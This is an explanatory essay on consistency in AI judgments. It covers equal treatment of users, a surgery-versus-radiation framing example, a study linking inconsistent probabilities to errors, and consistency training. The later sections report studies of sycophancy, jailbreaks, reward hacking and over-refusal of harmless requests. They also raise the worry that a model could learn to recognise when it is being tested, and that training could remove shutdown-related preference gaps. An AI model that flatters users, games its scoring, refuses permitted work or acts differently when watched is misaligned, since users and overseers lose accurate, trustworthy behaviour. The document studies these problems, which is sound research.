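An AI system can treat users equally without applying one moral outlook to all of them. According to Wasson and colleagues, Haas and colleagues argue that a system with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments in parallel instead of holding one consistent set. Wasson and colleagues suggest testing for this with the random-utility model, which allows choices to come from several rankings. But a system that drew an outlook at random for each conversation would pass this test even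 though it could give opposite verdicts to two people with the same values.

The outlook should therefore depend on the user's stated commitments. Pres and colleagues propose that users with the same value profile should receive answers that agree on everything relevant, and that the model shouldn't impose one group's values on another where the values conflict. They add that users should provide the profile or consent to it, and that a model shouldn't infer it from protected attributes. If a user states no commitments, the model can explain how the main outlooks differ on the question. Wasson and colleagues note that a single ranking may be the right target where an official protocol governs the decision, as when a hospital decides whom to treat first.

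| Requirement | When it applies | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of labels or random order | Always | Verdicts or long-run picks follow the letter or position |
| No dominated choices | Always | The model takes an option that is worse in some respect and better in none |
| No strict cycles | Always | A cycle persists when "no preference" is allowed and the preferred options are made slightly worse |
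| Improvements never count against an option | Always, for features that are good throughout the range | The model prefers the worse of two otherwise identical options |
| Description invariance, procedure invariance and menu independence | When the wording, method or menu reveals nothing relevant | Definite answers still change after the facts are complete |
| No dominated combinations | When choices serve the same person or owner | Other available choices would have given a better total |
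| Reasons for moral verdicts | When verdicts on similar cases differ | The model names no relevant difference, or changing that difference has no effect |
| Equal treatment | When users have the same facts and stated values | Phrasing or background changes what they receive |

### A patient chooses between surgery and radiation

Suppose a patient asks a medical adviser built on a language model, "My doctor says 10 in 100 people die from this operation. Should I have it, or should I have radiation?" The doctor's figures are invented for this example.

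| Treatment | Die within a month | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 10 in 100 | 40 in 100 |
| Radiation | 0 in 100 | 30 in 100 |
| An older operation | 12 in 100 | 38 in 100 |

At first the model has only one figure and the doctor's wording. It may treat the mention of deaths as a slight sign that the doctor is worried, and so be more hesitant than if the patient had written that 90 in 100 survive. But it should also ask for the missing figures and for the doctor's opinion, which is much better evidence than a guess based on one word.

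Once the patient has sent the table and said that the doctor has no preference, the wording of the question gives the model no further information. Whether the question mentions deaths or survivors, the model should explain that surgery causes 10 more early deaths per 100 patients than radiation but leaves 10 more people alive after five years. If it calls surgery riskier in one version than in the other, it has made an error.

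The older operation is worse than surgery on both measures, so the model should never recommend it. Including it on the list also should not make surgery look better compared with radiation.

The choice between surgery and radiation depends on what the patient wants. Radiation is better for a patient determined to attend a wedding in three weeks, while surgery is better for one who cares most about living at least five years. A patient may also place special value on having no early risk at all. That preference can conflict with the independence axiom, but it isn't a mistake for the model to correct.

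If the patient can't decide how to weigh the two risks, the model can say that neither treatment is clearly better and explain what would settle the choice. It should say so under both wordings. If the patient insists on a suggestion, the model can follow a rule fixed in advance, such as suggesting the treatment that is easier to stop or change later. It should explain that it is using a rule to settle an open choice.

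An evaluator can now vary the case. Reducing early deaths from surgery to 8 in 100 must not make the model less favourable to surgery, though the model may still leave the choice open. Swapping the rows of the table should not change its answers. If the model picks surgery as definitely better for this patient but scores radiation higher out of ten, it has violated procedure invariance.

The patient chooses radiation, and two relatives ask the model whether that was wrong. One calls the choice "giving up on the best chance of a long life", and the other calls it "refusing to gamble with the next month". Each description mentions a real consideration, so the model should discuss both considerations with each relative and give both relatives the same verdict.

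Finally, a second patient sends the same table and describes the same wishes, but begins by writing that 90 in 100 people survive the operation. This patient should receive the same advice as the first. If the model had based its advice on the opening words, it would have treated the two patients unequally, even if neither received a worse treatment.

### Does inconsistency reveal mistakes?

Two inconsistent probabilities can't both be right, so inconsistency might help identify wrong answers even when nobody knows the truth. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested this on seven models in October 2026. The models read short records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and estimated related probabilities in separate conversations.

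Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a source is careful. It thinks a reported claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if it is careless. The probability of the claim should then be

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

If the model gives 65% when asked directly, its answers conflict. Potash measured the size of such conflicts in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average gap, at 0.08, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.12. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest, at 0.37.

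Every question had a known correct probability, so Potash could compare consistency with accuracy. Larger conflicts were associated with larger errors in all seven models (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). When a conflict exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the conflict was at most 0.1. Part of this relationship is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

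When a model's direct answer conflicts with the answer calculated from the parts, the conflict doesn't show which one is wrong. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was inconsistent, its direct answer was usually further from the truth, but for Haiku the calculated answer was worse. Making one answer match the other could therefore spread the error. Consistent answers weren't always accurate either. Even where the conflict was small, Gemini's direct answers had an average error of 0.41, or roughly 10 percentage points near 50%.

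Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate conflicts that depended on the wording from conflicts that persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's conflicts mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would help. More of Gemini's conflicts persisted, and asking again wouldn't remove those.

These findings concern questions with correct answers. Inconsistent choices between careers may only mean that the model doesn't rank them, so inconsistency is a good reason to check a factual estimate but a weaker reason to think that a preference is wrong.

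### Training for consistency

Andrews proposes three penalties that developers could use in both testing and training. The first is the budget test. The second applies to probabilities and equals the profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model. For example, if a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, the bettor can stake 50 cents against each. Whatever the weather, the bettor wins 30 cents on one bet and loses 20 cents on the other, so the penalty is 0.10. The third tests whether a model's investments under uncertainty fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function.

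None of the penalties requires human labels, and Andrews shows that each can be calculated efficiently. But Andrews hasn't trained a model with them, and stresses that a model could pass all three tests and still have terrible goals or absurd beliefs.

Pres and colleagues give a more general formula. A consistency score φ is 0 if a set of answers has the required relationship and −1 if it doesn't. The developer then trains the model to maximise

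ordinary training objective + λ × average φ,

where λ determines how much consistency counts. They keep the ordinary objective because a model could otherwise avoid contradictions by giving empty, cautious answers. They too report no experiments, and they don't recommend perfect consistency, which could make a model too rigid. They also discuss the worry that strong pressure for consistency might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when people are testing it. They don't think this outweighs the benefits, because a model that describes its own behaviour reliably should be easier to oversee.

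Other researchers have trained models for consistency. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, asked a model a plain question and trained it to give the same answer after they added an irrelevant cue, such as a user's remark that they like answer A. If y is the model's answer to the plain question, the training minimises

−Σ log P(y | x)

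over the versions x that contain a cue, as *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) sets out. Irpan and colleagues also tried a variant that makes the model's internal activity similar with and without the cue.

In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller open models, both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, and training on answers did so without lowering scores on a test of general knowledge. Training on answers was also much better at stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to fulfil requests it would normally refuse. On one test, it reduced their success rate against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous.

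This method assumes that the answer to the plain question is good. Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it isn't, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained open models to misbehave, for example by confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. The method Irpan and colleagues used on answers raised sycophancy by 10 percentage points on average, and the method for internal activity raised it by 18.8.

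Africa and Mani say their results differed from the earlier ones because their models were already sycophantic, so the answers used as training targets were often sycophantic too. The increase averaged 19.8 points in Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions, but versions with that training showed almost no net change. Consistency training also reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, in 63% of 175 runs. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and repeating safety tests afterwards.

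### Invented preferences and lost clues

Consistency training can create a preference where a model had none. Suppose a model doesn't rank two careers and picks each half the time. Two independent picks will agree half the time, so the average φ is −0.5. If training makes the model pick one career 90% of the time, two picks agree with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82,

and the average φ rises to −0.18. A model that always picks the same career scores a perfect 0, whichever career it is. The training therefore rewards a firm preference that nothing in the model's values supports. It could also close the preference gaps about shutdown that Thornley wants to build into agents.

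Developers can reduce this risk by counting "no preference" as a consistent answer. The model might then give that answer to every question, so the training set also needs questions where one option is clearly better. Where the model has to pick, developers can train it to follow an openly stated rule instead of rewarding whatever habit it develops.

Training can also teach a model to ignore useful evidence. In the earlier example, doctors' wording hints at whether a new treatment beats the standard one, and a model that uses this clue guesses correctly 70% of the time. If training makes it treat "survival" and "mortality" as interchangeable, it is right only 50% of the time. Andrews would penalise inconsistencies caused by paraphrases, which makes sense for a complete betting problem but could penalise a sound inference here.

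Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much. Changes of label and random changes of order are always safe to use in training because they carry no information about the options. For changes of wording, developers should use prompts that state all the relevant facts, and mix in prompts where the wording is informative and the estimate should change. They can then compare the model's estimates when a doctor chose the wording with its estimates when the wording was chosen at random, to see whether training has removed valid inferences from wording along with the error.
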